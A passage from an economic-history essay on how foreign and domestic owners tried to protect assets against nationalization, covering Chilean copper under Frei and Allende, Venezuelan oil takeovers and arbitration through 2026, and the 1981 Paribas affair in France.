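The last arrangement brought in Europe and Japan. The joint company signed long-term contracts to supply copper, then sold the right to collect the customers' payments. Italian-led European banks paid $30 million for these rights, and a Japanese group led by Mitsui paid $15 million. Both groups would be repaid only if the mine kept delivering copper. If a seizure interrupted production, the customers would lose their copper and the banks their payments, and both could appeal to their own governments or refuse to do business with Chile. Moran notes that this isn't a cheap way to raise money, because it moves the risk onto lenders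 and customers without reducing it.

Haldeman said that nobody would be able to expropriate Kennecott "without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents". The plan did at least get the expansion built. By Eaton and Gersovitz's reasoning, a penalty for seizure lets investors invest more. Here, Kennecott had refused to finance the expansion alone, but it went ahead once others also stood to lose from a seizure.

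The plan had a weakness, however, because most of the new allies cared about their loans, not about who owned the mine. Chile could satisfy them by taking over the debts and still seize Kennecott's shares. It more or less did this in 1971, when it agreed to assume the mining companies' debts of $728 million, except for any loans it judged badly spent. Heavy debts can also make a government more tempted to break an agreement. A CIA memorandum calculated that Chile would gain most from cancelling Frei's agreements in 1971–73, when large payments to Anaconda and on the expansion loans fell due.

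Moran adds that Kennecott prepared for a different kind of president than Chile got. When it made these arrangements, most people in Santiago expected Frei's successor to be another Christian Democrat or a conservative, who might moderate his demands under some foreign pressure. They didn't foresee that almost every party would come to support nationalization.

### Anaconda sells late

Kennecott accepted Chileanization, but Anaconda turned it down for its two main mines, Chuquicamata and El Salvador. Anaconda promised to raise production instead, and sold the state only a quarter of Exótica, a new mine. For a while this looked like the better choice. According to *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards 2025), the price of copper rose by about half between 1964 and 1969, and Anaconda kept its full share of the profits. But the boom also gave Frei's opponents an argument Vernon would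 have recognized, that the state had settled for too little.

By May 1969 the American embassy was reporting that full nationalization was increasingly likely. Anaconda sold 51% of Chuquicamata and El Salvador at the end of that year for about $175 million. Chile paid with promissory notes spread over twelve years at 6% interest, and by the time of the nationalization Anaconda had received only about $35 million. Fleming (1973), in *The Nationalization of Chile's Large Copper Companies in Contemporary Interstate Relations*, records that the government guaranteed these notes too. But unlike Kennecott, which had already received its price and lent it out again, Anaconda was still owed most of its price, so the next government could treat that debt as part of the bill for nationalization.

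### The amendment and "excess profits"

Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in September 1970 with about 36% of the vote. The Christian Democratic candidate, who also wanted immediate nationalization, took about 29%. On 11 July 1971 Congress unanimously approved a constitutional amendment that transferred the large mines to the state. Allende's lawyers had chosen an amendment over an ordinary law because it would cancel the 1960s contracts, including the legal assurances Frei had given the companies.

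The amendment based compensation on each mine's book value, which is roughly what the owners had spent on it, less depreciation. It allowed several deductions, including one for "excess profits" since 1955. The Comptroller General, the state's auditor, announced the results in October 1971. The table gives them in millions of dollars. Negative figures are amounts the company supposedly owed Chile.

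| Mine | American company | Book value | Revaluation | Ore deposits | Defective assets | Excess profits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Teniente | Kennecott | 318.8 | 198.5 | 0.2 | 20.5 | 410.0 | −310.4 |
| Chuquicamata | Anaconda | 242.0 | – | 5.4 | 13.1 | 300.0 | −76.5 |
| El Salvador | Anaconda | 68.4 | – | 0.4 | 5.6 | 64.0 | −1.6 |
| Exótica | Anaconda | 14.8 | – | 0.3 | 4.6 | – | 10.0 |
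| Andina | Cerro | 20.1 | – | 1.5 | 0.3 | – | 18.3 |

Allende counted any annual profit above 12% of book value as excessive. His advisers had suggested 10%, and he hoped that raising the figure would placate the companies and Washington. The increase made little difference, because the method added up more than fifteen years of excess profits and subtracted the total from a single year's book value. If a mine's book value had stayed constant, an average annual profit of about 18% would have cancelled all of its compensation.

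Fleming puts the El Salvador mine's average profit at 11.8%, just below the limit, yet the government still deducted $64 million. According to Edwards, the government assessed each year separately, so years below the limit did not offset years above it.

Kennecott replied that El Teniente had earned it only $253.3 million in the whole period, less than the $410 million in "excess" profits. Edwards found that Codelco's yearly figures overstate Kennecott's later rates of profit, because they compare profits with the mine's value before the 1967 revaluation. They show the rate jumping from 33% in 1966 to 205% in 1969, but on the new value the 1969 figure is 77.5%. Edwards couldn't check the $410 million because the study behind it has disappeared.

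Edwards also argues that part of the profit was fair compensation for the risk of expropriation. Suppose a company can earn 11.6% in a safe country, which was Kennecott's worldwide average. In a risky country, it faces a 10% chance each year of a seizure that pays only half of what its property is worth. Its expected loss is 5% a year, so it needs a higher return in the years without a seizure. Edwards puts the required return at 22%, but his formula gives about 17.5%. His argument still holds, because 17.5% is well above Allende's limit and a company held to that limit would have lost part of its compensation for the risk. But Kennecott's profits averaged about 32% even after Edwards's adjustments, so this risk explains only part of them.

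Edwards calculates that a sounder valuation would have left some compensation for all three of the older mines, even with a deduction for profits above 14%. He estimates $30 million to $72 million for El Teniente.

### The condition of the mines

The amendment's drafters seem to have expected the companies to run down their assets or hide information. The amendment allowed the Comptroller to deduct money for equipment that didn't work or came without spare parts, and for geological studies the companies handed over without the maps and data needed to use them. Inspectors were at the mines by mid-July 1971, and the government also brought in French and Soviet mining engineers.

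Both foreign reports leaked in September. The opposition newspaper *El Mercurio* printed the French one, which Fleming describes as only mildly critical of American management. The left-wing *El Siglo* responded by printing the Soviet report, which was much harsher. The government's supporters said the French had not stayed long enough to judge. The opposition accused the Soviet engineers of spending their time learning the language and stealing technology. Lawyers at the Chilean embassy helped Fleming, but he took his account of the French report from the *Washington Post* and his account of the Soviet one from a Kennecott pamphlet. He does not report that either team accused the companies of deliberate damage.

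The Comptroller's figures suggest that the problem was fairly small. He deducted $44 million for defective assets across all five mines, or under 7% of their book value, compared with $774 million for excess profits. Without the deduction for defects, El Salvador would have qualified for about $4 million, but Kennecott would still have owed almost $290 million for El Teniente. The largest deduction for defects relative to book value, 31%, was at Exótica, which had been operating for less than a year at the end of 1970, so years of neglect can't explain its faults. Kennecott disputed the deductions, and Moran notes that its lawsuit in France required the court to reject the claim about defective installations.

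An owner can also run down a mine in two cheaper ways that wouldn't appear in a list of faulty equipment. One is high-grading, or mining the richest ore first. For example, a mine might have two years of ore left for a mill that can process 10 million tons a year, with half the ore containing 2% copper and half 1%. If the owner mixes the two, the mill produces 150,000 tons of copper each year. If the owner takes the rich ore first, it produces 200,000 tons and then 100,000. The total is the same, but if the owner has a 30% chance of losing the mine after the first year, the expected output is 270,000 tons from high-grading and 255,000 from mixing. A new owner who takes over after the first year of high-grading gets 100,000 tons instead of 150,000 from the same amount of ore.

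The other practice is to put off removing waste. In an open pit such as Chuquicamata, miners have to clear away worthless rock to reach the next ore. An owner who stops clearing it saves money immediately and leaves the backlog to the next owner. Neither practice damages equipment, and the Comptroller's four main categories of deduction covered neither. High-grading does not prove bad faith, because a company with no fear of seizure may also prefer to have its copper sooner. Proving bad faith would require yearly records of ore grades and waste removal that show a clear change after the 1970 election.

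Output figures are weak evidence of whether the companies ran down the mines. Moran reports that Chile produced about 712,000 tons in 1971, which was 13% more than in the companies' best year but well short of the 1,054,000 planned under their management. The increase suggests that the owners hadn't stripped the industry, but two of the five mines were new, and their copper could have hidden a decline at the older ones. Moran also reports a substantial rise in the cost per ton and takes this to mean that more of the income was going to miners. Poorer ore or a backlog of waste would also have raised costs.

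Management troubles may also have lowered output. The journalist Norman Gall reported in *Dissent* magazine that 40 people lost their jobs after a failed strike by supervisors. A mine that loses experienced supervisors may well produce less, whatever the state of its equipment, because it loses tacit knowledge, the know-how that isn't in any document a state could seize. But these people were dismissed after a strike, so Gall's figure isn't evidence that the companies had moved their staff abroad.

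The dates also limit what the companies could have done. They had about ten months between Allende's election and the amendment, and the state owned 51% of the three older mines throughout.

### What the companies recovered

Chile missed the first payment on Kennecott's loan, due on 31 December 1971, and said it would decide what to do about the loan once it had settled the compensation. Kennecott sued in New York at the start of February. Within three weeks, the court had frozen the assets within its reach that belonged to the Chilean government and to the commission running the mine. Chile agreed to resume payments, the two sides settled the suits on 31 March, and by July Kennecott had received $11.5 million. Chile withheld only $8.6 million of the $93 million due with interest, arguing that the joint company had not spent that part usefully.

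The American insurance mainly served to put pressure on Chile. In September 1971, Ambassador Edward Korry told Allende that the dispute involved the United States government because its agency had insured the companies. Kennecott had planned for this sort of intervention. But President Nixon had decided within two weeks of Allende's election to try to keep him out of office, so it is hard to say how much of the later pressure was due to Kennecott. A threat of American hostility also has less effect on a government that already expects it.

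Anaconda fared worse under Allende. The government counted the $35 million it had already paid as an advance on compensation. It had decided that no compensation was due, so it refused to pay the rest. Anaconda also sued in New York, and the court froze assets of two Chilean state corporations.

Anaconda also had a dispute with its insurer, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), which had taken over AID's insurance. Anaconda had used standby coverage, which OPIC said it had never meant to apply to money already invested. They also disagreed about whether Anaconda was still covered after selling control of its mines. In *Anaconda Company and Chile Copper Company-Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1975), arbitrators evidently found OPIC liable but left the amount for later. OPIC then challenged the decision before a federal judge, Thomas Flannery. The arbitrators' footnotes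 cite Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay*.

OPIC had good reason to resist paying claims. In June 1973, the GAO, Congress's auditor, put OPIC's reserves at $142.5 million and the claims against it from all countries at $394.2 million. Investors who insure against expropriation therefore also have to consider whether the insurer can pay.

The military government that took power in the coup of September 1973 wanted to restore commercial relations with the United States, and in 1974 it agreed to larger settlements of $253 million for Anaconda and $68 million for Kennecott. Fortín's *Compensating the Multinationals* (1975) observes that the companies stood to receive far more than under the 1971 terms. The increase resulted from the change of government, not from either company's precautions.

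Relative to book value, Kennecott appears to have done better than Anaconda, although it received only 25% of what it had claimed and Anaconda received 78%. The size of a claim isn't a good measure of a loss. Including earlier payments, Anaconda received about $288 million for mines with a book value of $342 million in 1969. If Kennecott's $68 million came on top of its loan repayments, it received roughly $150 million for a mine with a book value of about $70 million before the revaluation.

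By that measure Kennecott did better, although El Teniente was worth much more than $70 million. Edwards estimates that the whole mine was worth $482 million to $666 million in 1970, after debts, which would make Kennecott's 49% worth at least $236 million. Kennecott recovered most of the money it had turned into an enforceable loan, but less than a third of the value of the shares it still held.

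## Venezuelan oil, 1971–2010

Venezuela nationalized foreign oil companies in 1976 and again in 2007. Before the first takeover, the companies knew that many of their concessions would end in the early 1980s. They cut investment and looked for little new oil. But the cuts began about 25 years before the deadline, and rising taxes and cheap Middle Eastern oil explain much of the decline. Before the second takeover, ExxonMobil put projects it couldn't move under a Dutch company, which let it bring a claim against Venezuela under a treaty. It won, but Venezuela still hadn't paid the award in November 2026. In 2010 the government seized eleven drilling rigs that an American contractor had shut down over unpaid bills.

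### A deadline in the 1980s

Oil companies had turned from Mexico to Venezuela in the 1920s, and a 1943 law set their terms for years to come. They accepted an income tax in return for longer concessions and the promise of new land. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, describes an expansion that lasted until 1958. Many concessions were due to expire in the early 1980s (1983 is the date usually given), when the fields would revert to the state.

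A known date for losing an asset affects a company differently from a constant risk of seizure. The repair in the earlier example costs 10 and yields 4 a year for five years. A company certain to keep the asset for three more years would get back 12 and make the repair, but with two years left it would get back only 8 and skip it. Ordinary maintenance should therefore continue until shortly before the deadline. Exploration should stop much earlier, because a company may need ten years or more to find a field, develop it and recover its money.

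A company preparing to leave can also increase output, because it has a deadline for extracting the oil. In Çakır Melek's example, a company with 100 barrels in the ground minimizes its costs by extracting 10 a year for ten years. If its rights will end after two years, any oil left in the ground after that is worth nothing to it, so it extracts more than 10 in each of those years.

### Investment before the first takeover

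The Venezuelan figures fit this pattern, at least on the surface. Çakır Melek found that capital spending fell by more than 70% between 1958 and 1961, while holding steady in the rest of the world, and didn't recover before nationalization. From the early 1960s the industry extracted more oil each year than it added to its reserves, yet output kept rising until 1970. According to the CIA's *Venezuela* (1972), a memorandum on foreign investment, American oil companies' depreciation exceeded their new spending in every year from 1962 to 1967. The book value of their holdings dropped from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion.

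But in 1958 the concessions still had 25 years to run. Few oil projects take that long to pay for themselves, so the expiry date alone can't explain such a sudden fall. Drilling and employment had begun to decline in 1957, before the government changed its policy. After the dictatorship fell in 1958, the new authorities raised taxes and stopped granting concessions. The CIA thought they stopped mainly to conserve oil, but the decision left the companies with less land to explore and suggested that their existing concessions would not be replaced when they expired. Çakır Melek argues that these measures led the companies to expect a takeover, and notes that Shell began shifting its operations elsewhere in the 1960s.

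Taxes would have discouraged investment even without that expectation. The table gives the CIA's figures for the government's share of gross oil profits (before royalties and income tax).

| Year | Government's share | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 52% | Last full year of the dictatorship |
| 1967 | 68% | Tax increases in 1958 and 1966 |
| 1969 | 71% | – |
| 1970 | 78% | Top income tax rate rises from 52% to 60% |
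| 1971 | 85% (estimate) | Government raises the official oil prices on which it charges tax |
| 1972 | 90% (estimate) | Government raises those prices again |

The companies also had cheaper oil elsewhere. The CIA put the cost of producing a barrel in 1972 at 51 cents in Venezuela and 12 cents in the Persian Gulf. Venezuela's share of world oil exports fell from a third to about 14% during the 1960s. A company might well have chosen to explore in the Gulf even if Venezuela had offered it a permanent concession. Rising output is also weak evidence that the companies feared expropriation, because a company will keep pumping from finished wells as long as the price covers the cost of running them.

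The evidence that fear of expropriation reduced investment is stronger for the last few years before the takeover. The number of wells drilled in Venezuela fell by 53% between 1971 and 1975, while higher prices were increasing drilling in the United States. By then the deadline was close enough to make a new exploration project unattractive. But if the government was taking 90% of profits, high prices gave companies little reason to drill even without the threat of a takeover.

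Çakır Melek's model of the industry accounts for about 80% of the pattern in output per worker between 1961 and 1980. It is less useful for separating the effects of fear of seizure from those of high taxes, because it treats nationalization partly as a permanent tax increase that the companies expect.

Çakır Melek's data also show that foreigners fell from 12% of the workforce in 1957 to about 2% at nationalization, and their share of white-collar jobs fell from 25% to 4%. More than 70% of the foreigners still there in 1970 had been to university. She thinks the industry lost know-how that local recruits couldn't replace. She contrasts Venezuela with Saudi Arabia, where foreigners still made up almost half the workforce of Aramco, the main oil company, after the state took control. Saudi output rose by 167% in the 1970s, while Venezuela's fell by more than 40%.

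The comparison is suggestive, but Saudi oil was also much cheaper to produce. The fall in foreign staff also does not show that companies were moving people out of the government's reach. Once local workers had learned the business, a company would replace expensive foreigners whether or not it expected to lose its fields.

### The 1971 reversion law

In July 1971 President Rafael Caldera signed a law on the assets that would revert to the state. The CIA thought one of the law's main provisions, a compulsory repair fund, might reflect the oil companies' earlier disinvestment.

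The law widened the list of assets that the companies would have to hand over to include pipelines, refineries and office buildings outside the concession areas, so a company could no longer keep its investment by building on other land. The government could also regulate exploration and drilling, and cancel the concession of a company that disobeyed. Çakır Melek adds that the law required the companies to gradually transfer concession areas they had not exploited.

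The repair fund required companies to deposit 10% of their annual depreciation allowances in an escrow account that neither side could freely use. When a concession expired, the government would use the money to repair or replace equipment that officials judged to be in poor condition, and refund the rest. The companies estimated that the deposits could reach $45 million a year, about 11% of their net earnings in 1970. Twelve years of deposits at that rate would have totaled $540 million.

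The deposit was a sensible answer to the maintenance problem. With one year left, a repair that costs 10 brings the company only 4, so it would normally skip the work. But if officials will deduct 10 from its deposit for the missing repair when the concession ends, the company pays either way, so it does better to make the repair now and collect the 4. However, the scheme works only if officials return the money to companies that maintained their equipment, and the law didn't define "poor" condition. A company that expected to lose its deposit whatever it did would have treated it as another tax.

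A decree in December 1971 also required companies to submit their yearly plans for output, exports and other operations for approval. A second decree required them to keep exports in each quarter of 1972 close to the record levels of 1970. If a company's sales fell by more than 10%, the penalties could take half or more of its net earnings. The export rule pushed companies to keep extracting oil quickly, which the deadline already encouraged, and did nothing to encourage exploration.

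Some companies were still willing to invest after the reversion law. Between July and September 1971, Shell, Occidental and Mobil signed contracts to develop fields in southern Lake Maracaibo at a cost of about $200 million. Creole Petroleum, the country's largest producer and an affiliate of Jersey Standard (later Exxon), planned to spend $45 million on expanding a plant that removed sulphur from oil. The CIA reports that Caldera had privately promised to apply the law reasonably. The companies were contesting the law in Venezuelan courts. After the December decrees, most of them cut their investment plans, and Creole said it would ignore the quotas and refuse to pay penalties.

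The law didn't revive exploration, since the 53% fall in drilling came after the government gained the power to regulate it. The threat of cancellation was also bound to weaken, because a company has less to lose as its concession nears its end. The law may have improved maintenance, but the government took over the industry before the inspections on which the refunds depended could take place.

### The takeover comes early

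According to a chronology in the Venezuelan magazine SIC (1976), the government created a commission on reversion in March 1974, Congress passed a nationalization law in August 1975, and the state took possession of the industry on 1 January 1976. The takeover came about 21 months after the commission was created and some seven years earlier than the companies had expected.

In 1972 the CIA argued that the approaching reversion would make immediate nationalization less attractive, because the government would soon get the properties anyway, but the deadline did not protect the companies. They had muted their complaints for fear of provoking a takeover, and they had almost no American insurance against one, mainly because OPIC would not cover oil concessions or exploration. Çakır Melek suggests that the companies may have hastened the seizure by extracting oil rapidly, which officials could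 see as looting.

The nationalization law limited compensation to the net value of property, plant and equipment. Under such a rule, a company can recover some of the money it puts into a new pipeline, but gets nothing extra for the oil it has found. Çakır Melek cites two figures for what the state paid, $1.01 billion and $1.34 billion.

Çakır Melek also used her model to estimate what would have happened if the government had nationalized the industry without warning. Activity would have dropped suddenly, so short-run losses would have been larger. Long-run losses would have been smaller, because the industry would have earned more after nationalization. The estimate depends on the model's assumption that the companies were responding to an expected takeover, but it is a good reason for governments to be wary of announcing a seizure years in advance.

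### The Orinoco projects

Venezuela reopened its oil industry to foreigners in the 1990s. Joint ventures and service contracts with foreign companies added more than a million barrels a day of capacity, according to *The Collapse of the Venezuelan Oil Industry* (Monaldi, Hernandez and La Rosa, 2020). Some of the largest projects were in the Orinoco Belt, where the crude is so heavy that companies need costly plants to make it usable in ordinary refineries. Mobil, which merged with Exxon in 1999, had a stake in one of these projects, Cerro Negro, and in a separate oil project, La Ceiba.

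Much as in Vernon's original account, President Hugo Chávez began forcing the companies to renegotiate in 2004, when they had finished investing and the price of oil was rising. In 2007 he required them to give majority control to Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), the state oil company. Chevron and most of the others agreed to new terms, while ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left the country and went to arbitration.

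The government restricted oil production and exports in 2006 and 2007, and Mobil later claimed damages for those restrictions. Output figures from the months before the takeover would therefore be poor evidence that ExxonMobil was running down its assets.

### A Dutch owner for Venezuelan oil

ExxonMobil couldn't move Cerro Negro out of Venezuela, but it could hold its share through a company in the Netherlands, which, unlike the United States, had an investment treaty with Venezuela. In 2005–06 Mobil created a Dutch company, Venezuela Holdings B.V., and placed it above the American and Bahamian companies through which it held the two projects. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Mobil Corporation, Venezuela Holdings, B.V., et al. v. Venezuela*, Mobil told the government about the change in 2006 and the government didn't object.

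On 6 September 2007 the Dutch company and five other Mobil companies requested arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID 2010, decision on jurisdiction). Venezuela replied that Mobil had created the Dutch company to get access to the treaty and that this was an abuse.

The law firm King & Spalding explains that the tribunal considered it legitimate to restructure to gain treaty protection, but only for disputes that arose after the restructuring. Using a new company to bring an existing dispute under the treaty would be an abuse. McNair International's *ICSID Tribunal Awards US1.6 Billion Against Venezuela* reports that the tribunal refused to hear Mobil's claim about a higher income tax because Mobil and the government were already arguing about it before the restructuring. The tribunal did hear the claims about a later extraction tax, the limits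 on output and exports, and the expropriation.

A company can therefore protect itself against a dispute it fears but that hasn't yet begun. By 2005 Chávez had been renegotiating oil contracts for a year, so Mobil had reason to worry that he would go further. If Mobil had waited until the government demanded control of Cerro Negro, the same restructuring would probably have come too late. This rule favours companies that act early, when they are least certain they need protection.

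Mobil's restructuring was at most a limited kind of asset flight. It moved legal ownership to the Netherlands, but the wells and equipment stayed in Venezuela, where the government could seize them as easily as before. Like Kennecott's loan contracts under New York law, the Dutch company gave its owner a claim that Venezuelan courts could not dismiss.

### What the awards have been worth

ExxonMobil's affiliates sought up to $10 billion, according to Orinoco Tribune's *ExxonMobil Eyes Return to Venezuela Under Post-US-Bombing Hydrocarbons Framework*, an article sympathetic to the Venezuelan government. The tribunal awarded about $1.6 billion in 2014, but part of it was later annulled. A new award in 2023 was for about $985.5 million, plus interest and costs. NPR's *Oil giant ExxonMobil left Venezuela years ago. Now it's considering a return* (2026) reports that in September 2025 an American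 court ordered Venezuela to pay. An appeals court upheld enforcement in April 2026, but the award was still unpaid that November.

ConocoPhillips won much more than Exxon, about $12 billion, and most of that is also unpaid, according to Infobae's *Exxon y ConocoPhillips negocian garantías para regresar a Venezuela* (2026). Reuters' *Exxon studies Venezuela return as Chevron plots immediate production bump* (2026) puts Venezuela's combined debt to the two companies at over $13 billion. To collect an unpaid award, a company has to find property that a foreign court will let it take. ConocoPhillips has tried to seize PDVSA's assets abroad and joined a Delaware court's auction of the parent of Citgo Petroleum, a Venezuelan-owned American refiner.

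Lost investment may have cost Venezuela more. Monaldi and his co-authors write that the government signed deals with Chevron, Eni, Repsol, and Chinese and Russian companies, but most of the investment never came, despite high oil prices. National output fell from 3.4 million barrels a day in 1998 to 1.3 million at the end of 2018. The takeovers can't explain the whole decline, since PDVSA's own production was already falling and the country's institutions were weak. But investors did stay away after a seizure, as Eaton and Gersovitz's model requires.

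### Helmerich & Payne's rigs

Helmerich & Payne, a drilling contractor from Tulsa, Oklahoma, drilled for PDVSA in Venezuela with eleven land rigs, which were much easier to move than an oil field. OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma oil experiences in Venezuela* (2026) reports that PDVSA owed the company more than $63 million in 2008 and more than $100 million a year later. The company then declined to renew its contracts, packed up the rigs and stored them in its yards. All eleven were idle by December 2009, according to Upstream's *Venezuela's rig count plunges* (2009).

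In a lawsuit that Courthouse News describes, the company alleges that PDVSA employees and armed soldiers of the National Guard blockaded its premises at Anaco on 13 and 14 June 2010. Rafael Ramírez, the oil minister and president of PDVSA, soon asked the National Assembly to take the rigs. Eric Watkins (2010), in *Venezuela nationalizes H&P rigs*, reported on 2 July that the government had taken them.

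Ramírez presented the shutdown as sabotage. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Venezuela threatens to nationalize H&P-owned rigs*, he accuses groups opposed to the government of trying to "stymie" oil production. He also said the company had refused to negotiate a new contract when other foreign firms had agreed to. Green Left's *Venezuela*, a report sympathetic to the government, quotes his claim that the company had not even sat down to talk. The company's chief executive, Hans Helmerich, replied that "we simply wanted to be paid for work already performed". The company said it would sign new contracts once PDVSA made significant progress on the debt and on converting the company's earnings out of local currency. Fullbright (2010), a reporter in Tulsa, writes that it had also offered to sell the rigs to the government.

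Most of this points to a payment dispute. The debt came before the shutdown, and a company trying to save its rigs from seizure doesn't usually offer them to the government that might seize them. The company also kept the rigs in Venezuela for months after they stopped work, perhaps because it couldn't get permission to export them or thought it would soon need them again. Idle rigs also gave it a way to put pressure on PDVSA. By June 2010 it was claiming about $43 million, well below the 2009 figure, which suggests that PDVSA had paid some of the debt, unless the two figures cover different bills.

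Still, a company would also pack up a rig before shipping it abroad, so officials had some reason to worry that the rigs might leave. The claim that Helmerich & Payne was holding back national production is weaker. By PDVSA's own figures, the number of working rigs fell from 222 to 140 in the two years to December 2009. The company's rigs could account for at most 11 of the 82 that had stopped.

Helmerich & Payne is still in court. In September 2024, a federal judge in Washington found that the company had shown the expropriation was illegal and ruled that PDVSA must face the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Helmerich & Payne International Drilling Co. v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela*. Unlike ExxonMobil at Cerro Negro, the company had equipment it could move out of Venezuela, but only while it could still get the rigs across the border.

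### Talks about returning

In January 2026 American forces captured Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump urged oil companies to invest in Venezuela. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, told Trump that Venezuela had seized the company's assets twice and was "uninvestable" without major legal changes. ConocoPhillips's chief executive, Ryan Lance, said PDVSA might need restructuring and that banks would have to help pay for repairs. Trump told Lance that ConocoPhillips would get a lot of its money back, but also that he wanted to start afresh without looking at past losses.

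Later that month Venezuela's National Assembly changed the oil law to give private companies more control over their projects and set new limits on royalties and taxes. ConocoPhillips said in May that any decision to go ahead would have to include a way to recover what Venezuela owed it. Infobae reports that ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil wanted lasting contract terms, and that oil companies usually ask for clauses that stop later governments from changing a contract on their own and send disputes to international arbitration. ExxonMobil has already found that collecting an arbitration award can take a long time.

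On 9 November ExxonMobil signed a preliminary agreement with the government and PDVSA to look at possible projects. According to Crowley in *ExxonMobil signs deal with Venezuela in step toward re-entering the country*, the company called it a first step and said any investment would require "strong investment protections and competitive returns". Press reports in September said ExxonMobil was interested in its old field at Cerro Negro, now called Petromonagas. Woods argues that the company's experience with Canadian heavy crude would be useful in Venezuela. ExxonMobil therefore again has the bargaining power of a new investor. The agreement doesn't mention the unpaid award.

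Chevron stayed and accepted Chávez's terms. In 2026 it agreed to invest $7 billion, and it is in the best position to expand. Staying now looks like the better choice, but American sanctions restricted Chevron's use of its assets for years, and its prospects improved only after a military intervention that no company could have counted on in 2007.

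## Paribas in 1981 and British laws against asset stripping before nationalization

A domestically owned company usually has no foreign government to defend it against nationalization, but in a democracy its owners can expect months of notice, a price set by law and a hearing in court. In October 1981, a few months before the French state took over the bank Paribas, outside investors gained control of its Swiss and Belgian subsidiaries. Left-wing politicians accused the bank of keeping part of its property from the state. The nationalized bank later regained a majority of the Swiss subsidiary but had to share its management. Britain had passed laws against such disposals since 1949. These laws allowed a new state owner to recover property and payments, but did little about owners who stopped investing.

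### Moussa's offer to the Socialists

Paribas, an investment bank with interests in more than 40 countries, prepared for a possible left-wing government in the late 1970s. According to *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*, a company history on encyclopedia.com, the board set up ventures in Spain, Italy, West Germany and England to move as much capital as possible out of French jurisdiction. The right stayed in power then, but in May 1981 the Socialist François Mitterrand won the presidency, and his party promised to nationalize all the leading banks.

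Pierre Moussa, the chairman of Paribas, had friends among the new ministers and hoped for a compromise. *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal* (Brooks, 1981) reports that he proposed putting the foreign business into a separate company in which the state would hold only 20%. *An unacceptable face* (White, 1981), a column from Paris, reports that Moussa told the finance minister, Jacques Delors, that Saudi Arabia and Brazil would be hostile to a state-owned Paribas and that a new contract with an American oil company would lapse if the state took over.

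Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that two of the bank's foreign partners, Warburg in London and Sun Hung Kai in Hong Kong, supported Moussa and said they would end their partnerships with Paribas unless the government found a more reasonable solution. Like Kennecott in Chile, Moussa was trying to make the takeover more damaging for the government by involving foreigners, but his partners could only threaten to leave. He was also running an international publicity campaign, so their threats aren't independent evidence of what they would do.

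The bill that went to parliament in September covered the whole group, with only a promise that the state would sell the foreign holdings later. Moussa told his staff, "I've been fooled and manipulated."

### How control of the Swiss bank changed hands

France planned to take the parent company's shares. It would then control whatever the parent controlled on the day of the transfer, including foreign subsidiaries, without having to seize anything abroad. If the parent had already lost control of a subsidiary, the state would get only the parent's remaining stake and any money the parent had received for the rest.

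According to Brooks, Moussa first moved formal ownership of almost $200 million of foreign assets from the French parent to Paribas-Suisse, the Swiss subsidiary. He also moved shares in Paribas-Suisse from the parent to other subsidiaries. In October a Swiss finance company, Pargesa Holding, offered $420 million for Paribas-Suisse. Pargesa's backers included two companies in which Paribas held stakes. It owned more than 20% of the New York investment bank A.G. Becker and a minority stake in Power Corporation of Canada.

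Delors made Moussa announce that Paribas opposed the bid, but Pargesa bought 60% anyway, because the parent no longer held the shares it needed to stop the sale. Suppose a parent owns 70% of a foreign bank and can therefore block any bid. It sells 30% to an affiliate that has its own outside shareholders, keeping 40%. If the affiliate and the bank's other shareholders accept an offer, the bidder gets 60% even if the parent refuses. The arrangement works only if the affiliate can ignore the parent's instructions, and Brooks doesn't explain who controlled the subsidiaries that held the Paribas-Suisse shares.

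Paribas lost control of its Belgian holding company, Copeba, in the same month. The French national library's catalogue entry for *Pargesa Holding SA* describes the company as formed to take in the Belgian and Swiss assets, although it gives the date as 1982.

Brooks believes that Moussa had planned a separate international bank, with or without government approval, before the bill reached parliament. White reports a similar account from officials, who said that Moussa distanced himself from the bids when the Treasury summoned him, and promised to stop them. Moussa said publicly that Paribas opposed the Swiss bid, and he had argued all along that state ownership would drive away foreign clients. The best evidence against him is the earlier transfer of the Paribas-Suisse shares, which removed the parent's veto just before a group of its associates made an offer, although a bank may rearrange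 its holdings for many reasons.

In December a group of Communist senators asked for a commission of inquiry to propose ways to cancel the transactions. In *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*, the senators (Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues, 1981) also blamed the right for delaying the bill and so giving financiers time to act. The bill had attracted more than 1,000 amendments. Any government that lets parliament debate a takeover properly gives owners some time to act.

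### Resignation and trial

The board disowned Moussa, and he resigned on 21 October. Three board members were presidents of other companies that the state was about to nationalize, so they had their own relations with the government to protect.

The government couldn't find anything illegal in the separation of the Swiss bank, according to Brooks, and turned to an older case. In November 1980 customs officers had found details of 450 Swiss accounts that Paribas's exchange department had opened so that clients could move money out of France. They also found evidence that the bank had smuggled a client's gold coins to Canada. On 9 November 1981 the authorities charged Moussa and three senior members of the exchange department. French banks normally settled currency cases privately by paying a fine, and both Brooks and White thought the government was taking revenge.

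According to *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*, the court acquitted Moussa in 1984 and convicted three of his senior officers. The court gave all three heavy fines and prison sentences, but it suspended two of the prison sentences, and the third man was a fugitive. The charges concerned currency and gold, so the verdicts didn't settle whether the transfer of control to Pargesa was lawful.

### What the state lost and recovered

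The state took over the parent in February 1982 without control of Paribas-Suisse, which had accounted for nearly 40% of the group's international holdings. Foreign operations earned more than 70% of the group's consolidated profit in 1981 and more than 99% in 1982, according to a June 1984 report by the French Sénat.

But Pargesa had paid for its shares. If $420 million was the price of the whole Swiss bank, 60% would have cost about $250 million. The government had also said it would eventually sell the foreign holdings. Unless the price was too low, the government mainly lost the power to choose the buyer and when to sell.

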